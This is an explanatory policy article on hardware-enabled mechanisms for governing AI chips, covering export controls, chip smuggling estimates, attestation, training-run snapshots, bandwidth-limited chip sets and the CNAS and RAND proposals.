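# Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips: the range of proposed mechanisms and how they developed

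## What it means to govern AI chips through their hardware

Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips is the use of features in the chips, or in the equipment around them, to help enforce a policy or prove that someone complies with it. Such a feature is called a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. Some authors instead use "on-chip governance mechanism", a phrase from a January 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and expects rules on them to leave most other computing unaffected.

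Manufacturers already build rules into hardware for other purposes. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives several examples: an iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use the trusted platform module, a small security device in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. The AI proposals would apply similar techniques on behalf of a government or the parties to an international agreement.

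Interest in these mechanisms comes largely from the difficulty of monitoring chips after they are sold. According to CNAS, once an AI chip has left the United States, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds it or what it is doing. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction gives smugglers an opportunity. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to show inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

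Even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Whether or not any were smuggled, Nvidia had to send people to warehouses to look for the chips. In December 2025, it announced a software tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the tool lets customers monitor their chips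 across data-centre sites. This helps customers who want to keep count, but a smuggler has no reason to use it.

The case for HEMs goes beyond preventing smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues also want HEMs to let developers report how much computation a training run used without handing over their code, and to let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on military AI. Companies might also use HEMs to enforce their terms of service. Some of Nvidia's customers have bought gaming processors in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of its terms.

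### The export controls and the chips that get past them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the restrictions and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. At the same time, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from some controls.

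The government has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the agency never enforced. The new rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, exempting companies headquartered in the US. It also requires a licence for chips bound for any overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. Megaspeed had rented chips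 in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and Grunewald explains that this kind of arrangement was generally legal.

CNAS criticizes controls of this sort as hard to enforce and blunt. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose and blacklist it. A regulator who cannot see where chips go or how they are used has to restrict whole categories of sales, including those to harmless buyers. The controls also have to widen over time, because improvements in chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability every year. Better information could in principle allow narrower rules. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that governments would roll back existing controls, since that would take extremely high confidence in the mechanisms, but they think it feasible that reliable evidence of location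 could keep the controls from being extended to more countries.

The number of chips that have reached China illegally is uncertain by a factor of about five. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, without naming its source. The closest match is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It gives a median of 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. An older figure of 452,000, from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is similar but counts H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its computing speed. Epoch AI's median is higher in that unit, at 660,000 with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100. That median would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

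Epoch AI estimated these numbers in two ways. The export estimate starts with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips. Epoch discounted these for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with 25% as the middle value. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 125,000 at 80% detection and a million at 10%. The market estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), and adds a margin for buyers who bypass dealers. The export estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market estimate 700,000. The agreement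 is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates draw on some of the same reported cases.

Trade statistics may also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a possible sign of smuggled chips. There is no official count of smuggled chips. In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes his answers as evasive.

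### The equipment, from the die outward

A designer could place a HEM on the AI chip itself or in any of the several layers of equipment around it. The die, at the centre, is the piece of silicon that carries the computing circuits, and the H100's measures about eight square centimetres. The package around it joins the die to stacks of fast memory and gives both their electrical connections. A mechanism on the die is very hard to remove, but manufacturers can't add one to chips they have already made.

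Firmware is the low-level software, stored on the device, that controls the chip. The manufacturer can usually update it, which is a large practical advantage for governance because an update can reach chips that customers already own.

Chips for large-scale training typically sit eight to a board, connected by links that carry data many times faster than an ordinary network. The board goes into a server, along with conventional processors, network cards, power supplies and a small controller for remote management. The server's metal enclosure could have seals or sensors that show when somebody has opened it. In Nvidia's newer systems, the fast links connect 72 chips across a whole rack.

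The next layer out from the server is the cluster network, the cables and switches that let thousands of chips work on one model. O'Gara and colleagues single it out because the most advanced training depends on fast communication between chips, so a record of which chips can communicate with each other is a clue to what they could train. The outermost layer is the data centre, with its power supply, cooling, guards and doors. An inspector can read an electricity meter there without touching a chip. Mechanisms in the outer layers are easier to add to existing equipment, but smugglers can also leave them behind more easily, for example by pulling the boards that hold the chips out of a sealed server.

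### Keys, signed firmware and attestation

Most HEMs depend on digital signatures. The manufacturer creates two mathematically related numbers: a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed.

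When an iPhone powers on, its processor first runs a small program that Apple built permanently into the silicon. This program uses Apple's public key to check the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the phone does not start normally. The part of a chip that anchors this sequence, by holding the keys and ensuring that only approved firmware runs, is called its root of trust. Firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature is called signed firmware. Without this protection, a chip's owner could escape a rule in the firmware by installing a version that leaves it out. A signature shows that the manufacturer approved the code, not that the code is sound, so an old version with a known flaw will still pass unless the chip also rejects outdated releases.

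Attestation lets someone outside the machine make this check. A remote server sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running, combines it with the random number, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot record a valid answer and replay it later. The result is a signed statement about the identity or state of one device. It does not include the device's country or the purpose of its work unless the designers have added a way to measure them.

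A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company trained a model on a forbidden dataset, but the company will not show its data to anyone. The auditor's program could run inside the TEE, examine the data, and release only a yes or no, with an attestation that this program produced the answer. CNAS sees such designs as a way to check how someone uses a chip without spying or stealing trade secrets. Buyers still have some reason to be suspicious of government-backed security hardware. The US National Security Agency presented its Clipper chip as a security device, but it contained a back door that let officials reach private data.

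Unlike an iPhone's owner, who mostly benefits from the phone's defences, the owner of a smuggled AI chip is the adversary, and may have the chip in hand for years. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the keys stored on a chip, after which another machine could sign statements as if it were that chip. CNAS likewise notes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker who holds the hardware, and that AI chips would need considerable hardening. Engineers distinguish tamper-evident hardware, which shows visible traces of interference and so helps only if someone inspects it, from tamper-resistant hardware, which makes interference difficult.

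### Five questions that sort the designs

The proposals that use these parts differ widely, and an imaginary odometer for AI chips helps show how. A circuit on the die adds one to a counter for every hour the chip runs at more than half its full speed, and nobody can lower the count. Once a month the chip signs the reading, and the chip's owner forwards it to a regulator.

Mechanisms differ in the policies they can serve. One may establish a chip's location, check that its holder is authorized to use it, meter how much work it does, or limit the kind or size of the workload. The odometer meters work, so it cannot help enforce a rule about location, because a smuggled chip in Shenzhen and a lawful one in Ohio would send identical readings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly distinguishes checks on where a chip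 is, who has it and what it is used for. This matters for the November 2026 export rule, part of which depends on who rents the computing power, because a chip can be exactly where its seller said it would be and still serve a customer who needs a licence.

The odometer comparison is limited even for metering, because a reading from one chip can't show how much computation went into training a large model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in practice. At that rate, crossing the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 24,000 chips running for four months. To detect such a project, a regulator would have to add up readings from thousands of chips and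 also know that the chips had worked on the same model.

Mechanisms also differ in whether they produce evidence or enforce a restriction. The basic odometer is evidence-producing, because it only reports its count and people decide what to do. The same counter becomes restriction-enforcing if each chip gets an allowance of 4,000 hours and then stops until the regulator grants more. If nobody reads the odometer's reports or acts on them, a violation can go unpunished. The restriction-enforcing version can shut down a customer who has done nothing wrong if the counter is faulty or the regulator is slow to grant more hours.

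Where the counter sits in the equipment affects what it measures and who can defeat it. A counter built into the die stays with the chip wherever it goes, but cannot be added to chips already sold. A firmware counter could be added to many of those chips, though it would be only as trustworthy as the root of trust it relies on. Measuring electricity at the server's power supply would require no change to the chip, but an owner could escape the count by moving the chip to another server.

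Another design choice is whether the rules can change after the sale. If the half-speed cut-off is built into the circuit, owners will soon discover that a chip running at 49% of full speed adds nothing to the count, and the regulator can do nothing about it until the next generation of chips. An updatable cut-off solves this, and CNAS favours adjustable settings for at least some mechanisms because methods of AI development change faster than hardware does. But anyone who can sign an update, including a thief who steals the signing key, can also reduce a customer's 4,000 hours to 400. A foreign buyer has to take that into account before spending billions of dollars on the chips.

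Finally, when a chip exceeds its allowance, the device could respond by alerting the regulator, slowing the chip down, stopping it until someone renews the allowance, or disabling it permanently. A missing report is harder to handle, because the owner may have disconnected the chip from the network to hide it, or a cable may have failed. Owners could evade the rules by disconnecting their chips if missing reports had no consequence, but a rule that stops any chip that fails to report could halt a lawful data centre during a long network outage.

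## 2023: Recording training runs on the chip and limiting how many chips work together

A meter on each chip can count operations, but it can't show which chips worked on the same model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep traces of the models they train. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) A model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. Large models have too many weights for one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips, and each chip always holds the latest version of its share. The data, settings and random starting values of a run determine the weights almost completely, so a copy of one chip's share can serve as evidence about the whole run.

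The scheme is meant to let a government check its own companies, or let rival states check each other, much as international inspectors check nuclear sites. Shavit assumes that developers will break a rule only if they can still appear to comply with it.

### Snapshots and inspections

At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's worked examples, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint, and either stores it in memory that nothing else can write to or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer cannot later substitute different weights, because they would produce a different hash. The timing must be random because a developer who could predict a snapshot could load a harmless model just before it. The chip must also accept only signed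 firmware, and Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips.

Inspectors then examine some of the chips in person. Remote reports would be cheaper, but someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware checks. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. The inspectors read the hashes, look for signs of tampering, and compare the serial number with their records to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. An owner who does not want visitors in its data centre could instead remove the storage and send the servers to a neutral site.

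Inspectors may need to check only a small number of chips. Suppose 1% of a company's chips carry evidence of a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99% chance of missing the evidence. The chance of missing it 300 times in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so checking 300 randomly chosen chips finds the evidence with about 95% probability, whether the company owns 100,000 chips or ten million.

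A run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock, though, and that makes it harder to find. If the run needs *H* operations over *T* days, and each chip performs *a* operations a day, the developer has to use at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. Dividing by the total stock *C* gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chip must also have recorded a snapshot. If it records *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it holds at least one after an inspection period of *M* days is 1 − e<sup>−*fM*</sup>. This is about 95% with one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period. The chance that one inspection finds evidence is therefore:

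*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*fM*</sup>)

Inspectors need ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*) checks over the length of the run to succeed with probability *p*, where *q* is the chance that a single check succeeds. For a stock of 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of success, Shavit calculates that a year-long run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 771 checks. A run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take only 60. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 24,300, almost a quarter of the stock, which makes the scheme impractical for small runs.

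Snapshots taken before a run crosses the legal limit cannot show a violation, so these figures cover only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Regulators can compensate by searching for runs half as large. Stretching a run over more time would involve fewer chips but expose each to more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that this lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. If several companies pooled their chips so that each contributed only a few, inspectors would have to sample all the companies as if they were one owner, which takes many more checks. To find a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would need about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

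### The training history

A hash does not show whether the run broke a rule, so for each one the developer has to supply a training transcript that accounts for the snapshot. The transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the entire run to check the transcript would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would choose a few stretches between saved copies, repeat the training for those, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next copy. The match would not be exact, because small variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions produce different weights. Jia and colleagues had proposed this method in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs.

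Developers would be reluctant to show anyone their data or weights. Shavit suggests that they first submit only hashes of the transcript, and later load the real files into a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen stretches of training and reports a pass or a fail. It can also check the transcript against the rules, which might concern total computation, use of forbidden data or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. These rules are not stored on the chip, so regulators could change them without changing the hardware.

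Forgery is the hardest problem. A developer who has carried out a forbidden run knows its true history, and might spend more than the run itself cost to construct a false one that leads to the same weights. Researchers had already found ways to fool the 2021 method. A simpler trick is to present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. The firmware could also record a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer does not yet know what weights a false history must produce. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model can generate its training data during the run. Shavit left a provably secure method to later research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still classes the scheme as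 technically plausible but without a working prototype.

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme also needs a directory of owners. An international body would count the chips as they leave the factory and record each transfer until they reach their final owner. The count is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The hundreds of thousands of chips already sold are harder to include, because many lack the necessary security features and governments may not be able to find them.

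Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot yet reliably distinguish from AI training. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from recording. Regulators might restrict how the exempt chips connect to one another, to stop their owners from using them for a large training run.

### A set of 256 chips

In section D.2 of its October export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) asked for hardware that limits connections between chips and might earn an exemption. Its example is a product containing up to 256 AI chips, along with conventional processors and network cards. The chips could communicate quickly with one another, but the product's connection to anything outside would be limited to 1 gigabyte a second (GB/s) in at least one direction. Each device would prove to the others that it belonged to the product with a cryptographic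 signature, made using a private key held in a tamperproof root of trust. The agency wanted designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand.

RAND, a US research organisation, called such a group a "fixed set" in January 2024. Unlike Shavit's scheme, a fixed set restricts what the owner can do, without anyone having to know what the chips are computing. Limiting data flow in only one direction could be enough, because sets that train a model together must both send their own results and receive those of the others.

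A single set of 256 H100s could still perform about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is more than twice the computation used to train GPT-3, but only about 1/26 of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At that rate, one set would take about 31 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

An owner who wanted to train faster would have to combine sets. In ordinary training, each set would process a different batch of data, and all the sets would then average their proposed changes to the weights before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange would be 2,000 gigabytes. This would take about 33 minutes at 1 GB/s, compared with 40 seconds over a standard data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than six years. The proposed limit therefore looks effective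 against this kind of training.

### Training that communicates rarely

Each set can train its own copy of the model for, say, 50 steps before averaging the results with the others, which reduces the traffic fiftyfold compared with exchanging results after every step. In November 2023, while the agency was still accepting comments, Douillard and colleagues published one such method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). A later version sends the weights in portions while the chips continue to train, so they spend less time waiting. Developers can also compress what they send. Training for Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with about 73 billion weights, used exchanges compressed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

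These methods would remove most of the obstacle. Suppose each set processes a million tokens (words or parts of words) per step. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a step with a trillion weights takes 256 H100s about one minute. If the sets exchanged results after every step, they would wait 33 minutes for each minute of computing. Exchanging every 50 steps would let the 33-minute exchange run in the background during the next 49 minutes of computing. Compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would shorten the exchange to 14 seconds. However, Covenant-72B is the largest published model of this kind, and a model with a trillion weights may lose more quality under these methods.

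Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled much harsher conditions. The imagined developer hides its chips at sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s each. The sites communicate over internet connections of 100 megabits a second (Mbps), an eightieth of the agency's limit. According to the model, 34 sites with $31 million of hardware could do the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within two years, at about three times the cost of using a single cluster. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The cost of the smaller run depends on the connection:

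| Connection at each site | Sites needed for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million |

The agency's limit of 1 GB/s equals 8,000 Mbps, well above the fastest connection in the table. Even at 1,000 Mbps, the scattered chips would be about 82% as efficient as a single cluster, according to the model.

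These results are uncertain because Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to far larger runs. The headline totals also overstate how good the resulting models would be. A small site does not have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on much more data than is efficient. Adjusted for this, the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is equivalent to only about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The adjustment would matter less for the agency's sets, since 256 H100s have 16 times as much memory as 16.

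Rahman nevertheless writes that a fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs. This could be true if the set's bandwidth limit were very low, but it is hard to see how it could be true at 1 GB/s, since the developer in the same paper manages with an eightieth of that.

### Faster chips, bridges and breakdowns

The agency's example limits the number of chips, but not their speed. Each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 256 of them could perform about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles this. At that rate, a single set would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act, in a little over eight months without exchanging anything with another set. Limiting the set's total computing speed would prevent this better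 than limiting the number of chips, although better training methods would still reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

An attacker might also need to break into only a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues explain that these could carry the averaged updates from one set of chips to another while the rule stays in force on all the other chips. In Shavit's scheme, by contrast, the attacker would have to tamper with every chip used in the run and hope that the inspectors overlooked the damage. An attacker might also use the server's conventional processor to pass data between AI chips that aren't allowed to communicate directly. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to slow training, and suggest adding delays to that connection as a further deterrent.

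Hardware failures create another difficulty. Meta recorded 419 of them in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a set of 256 chips would have one about every eight days. The manufacturer therefore needs a secure way to admit replacements, but an attacker could try to use it to add extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open research question.

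### Lower limits and other replies

Supporters of the approach can reply that the agency's figure of 1 GB/s was too generous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests allowing small groups of chips to communicate internally at more than 400 gigabits a second, but with other groups at only about 1 Mbps, which is 8,000 times lower than the agency's figure. Exchanging a trillion weights at that speed would take 185 days, or about 30 hours with compression as strong as Covenant-72B's. Rahman's costs rise about ninetyfold when bandwidth falls from 100 to 10 Mbps, which also suggests that a sufficiently low limit would be a serious obstacle.

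Such a limit could still allow inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, because text takes up little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, 1 Mbps can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Loading a new model would be slow, because copying in a trillion weights would again take 185 days. The proposal would put the limit in special networking equipment, with a physical switch between a very slow and a normal setting that inspectors could verify. It would also set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. An owner could presumably load a model at the normal setting, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody also used that setting for training.

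The right bandwidth limit remains unsettled. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent the most advanced training while permitting legitimate scientific computing. Rahman's figures, published a month later, give a partial answer on preventing advanced training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term, especially through measures regulators can introduce quickly, such as requiring slower cables in data centres, but doubts that they will remain useful as distributed training improves. Designers later considered limits that a regulator could lower after the chips were sold.

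In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) proposed another alternative on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A chip could require remote approval once it detected that it was in a cluster above a certain size or connection speed. Like CNAS, Chaudhry and Klein considered broad export controls too blunt. They also urged the agency to support independent testing of the security features, which they thought needed improvement for some purposes.

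Rahman's recommendations rely little on bandwidth. A distributed run can need less than 40 Mbps per site, below the average upload speed of an American internet connection, so it would be hard to pick out from encrypted household traffic. Rahman instead recommends that governments keep a register of chips, reward whistleblowers, inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and require owners to register any cluster with more fast memory than 16 H100s. This last requirement would raise the cost of a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by about half. The register resembles Shavit's directory and becomes more useful when developers scatter their chips, because scattered training needs more chips. Shavit's inspections would still work if a developer divided a run among several data centres, as long as the chips in each recorded snapshots.

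According to Ansari, nobody had built chips that enforce such a bandwidth limit as of April 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its licence reviews for some chips bound for China in January 2026, it defined the eligible chips by their processing performance and memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, so capping it does not limit how many chips a buyer can connect.

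## January 2024: Chips that provide evidence and chips that refuse to run

Three months after the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for hardware that might qualify for an exemption, two American think tanks published studies of what such hardware could do. CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with IAPS on January 8. RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and five colleagues, on January 18. CNAS used the term "on-chip governance", but RAND's abbreviation, HEM, caught on, and by December 2024 CNAS was using it too.

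Shavit's snapshots give inspectors evidence to evaluate, while a fixed set restricts what the owner can do with the chips even without inspections. The CNAS design combines both approaches in one chip.

### Verification and operating licences

CNAS uses the term "verification" for the half of its design that produces evidence. The user of a chip makes a claim about what the chip is doing, and somebody else checks it. The claim might concern the dataset used in a training run or the amount of computation, which US developers had to report at the time if it exceeded a threshold. A program inside a trusted execution environment takes the measurements.

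Some claims are much easier to check than others. O'Gara and colleagues start with compute accounting, in which a chip signs readings from its own meters. Telling AI training apart from other work is harder because it requires reliable indicators, such as steady use near full speed, which a developer could disguise by adding irrelevant computation. Checking what a dataset contains is harder still, because each chip in a large run handles only part of the data. A developer could also report honestly on some chips and leave out the rest, so verification needs a separate way to establish which chips took part.

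The half that enforces restrictions is the operating licence, which the chip needs in order to keep working. CNAS compares it to the product key that unlocks commercial software, except that the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew it periodically. CNAS says the issuer might withhold the licence if the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user refuses to take part in legally required verification. In the second case, the licence makes the duty to provide evidence enforceable.

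With a hardened security module, every high-performance data-centre chip could both provide evidence and refuse to run. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, if the rules require it, that the chip has its own current licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The approved firmware would sign attestations and enforce any limits on use, so a regulator could introduce a new rule through a firmware update. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, owners would have to install the fix to keep using their chips.

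CNAS adds that governments would not have to use these features immediately. They could leave the licence requirement switched off and activate it if a threat emerged. This is attractive to a government unsure what AI will be able to do in five years. Foreign customers may like it less, since a chip that needs no licence when they buy it could need one later.

### How hostile the owner is

How much protection a mechanism needs depends on how far the chip's owner will go to defeat it. CNAS considers three settings and uses "adversary" to mean anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an American company evading a regulation.

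In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner is largely cooperative and will not put much effort into cheating, so firmware that uses the chip's existing security features may be enough. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will cheat if nobody can tell, as Shavit assumed AI developers would. Tamper-evident hardware can deter this owner if inspectors visit occasionally. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner does not mind leaving traces, so the hardware has to withstand the attack by itself. A military laboratory with smuggled chips would probably belong here, because no inspector is going to visit it.

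CNAS proposes introducing the mechanisms in the same order. Manufacturers would first use firmware updates to give exported chips an early form of operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. They would then make the chips tamper-evident and work towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. The early firmware version would go to places where diversion is likely, although it offers the weakest protection. CNAS presents it as an additional precaution for exports that are already planned, so the relevant comparison is with chips that have no protection.

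Exports to riskier destinations would depend on how well the security features withstood testing. CNAS wants the government to pay outside researchers for the flaws they find, starting with a public prize for breaking the security of AI chips already on sale.

CNAS estimates that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious work. The blog post *can hardware save us from software*, which discusses a table in the full report, gives four to eight years for complete tamper-proofing and only months for a basic firmware version. The shorter estimate must therefore cover something less than a chip that can resist a state indefinitely. Ansari says the same report allows a further four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. Even if the companies had started in January 2024, the chips would not be in widespread use until between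 mid-2029 and early 2032. CNAS had assumed that the companies would lead the work, but according to the blog post they did not, at least on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing.

Companies had little reason to start building these features, since they cost money and most customers have not asked for them. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department offer "advance export market commitments", binding promises of future access to foreign markets for firms that build specified features. The department might promise not to extend controls to more countries, or it might promise to stop presuming that it will refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China. These commitments would cost no public money, and companies have a lot of revenue at stake. But such a promise loses value whenever the government relaxes its controls for other reasons, as it did when it allowed sales of the H200 in December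 2025.

### RAND's two mechanisms and the H100

RAND's paper has a narrower focus, which its subtitle describes as "technical solutions to exempt items" from two export control categories that cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. An exempt chip might go to a buyer the US government does not trust, so a mechanism that only reported misuse would be a weak basis for exempting it. The paper therefore proposes two mechanisms that could limit what people do with the chips, according to its abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

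One is the fixed set, which closely follows the agency's own example. The other is offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence. Offline licensing controls who can use a chip and for how much work, while a fixed set limits only how chips combine, so its owner needs no permission after the sale. Progress in distributed training weakens the fixed set, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that progress to have less effect on licensing, since every chip in a distributed run would still need a licence.

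RAND examined how much of this Nvidia had already built into the H100. Ansari's account of the findings shows that many of the parts existed, but not the parts that would enforce a rule:

| Function | Already on the H100 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the chip's identity and firmware | Keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a check on signed firmware at start-up, and remote attestation | Resistance to a state that has the chip in its possession |
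| Measuring use | Counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, data sent over two kinds of connection, and power | Logic that sets a maximum according to a licence |
| Controlling connections | Fast links between chips in the same group | A limit on bandwidth outside the group |

The first gap in the table comes from Ansari's own assessment. Nvidia sells these security features to protect customers who share a cloud data centre, and a cloud company generally does not want to extract keys from its own chips.

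Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, though they look like the easiest part to reuse. Ansari points out that firmware interfaces give access to the counters, and considers them the weakest basis for metering when the owner is hostile. An owner who can reset a counter or alter its reading can keep the reading below the limit and continue running the chip. Ansari would use the counters only for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

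Licensing also requires memory that the chip's owner cannot erase, to record which licences the chip has already used. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has such memory, because the chip rejects outdated firmware and must therefore store the number of the oldest version it may accept. The documentation does not indicate how much space remains for licences.

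A bigger obstacle for verification is that the H100's trusted execution environment covers only one chip at a time. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the chip has dedicated circuits for encrypting its traffic with the rest of the server, but none for the much faster links to other AI chips. An auditor could use one H100 to test a finished model without seeing its weights, but could not use the environment to verify a training run on thousands of H100s. Nvidia has indicated that later products will support groups of chips.

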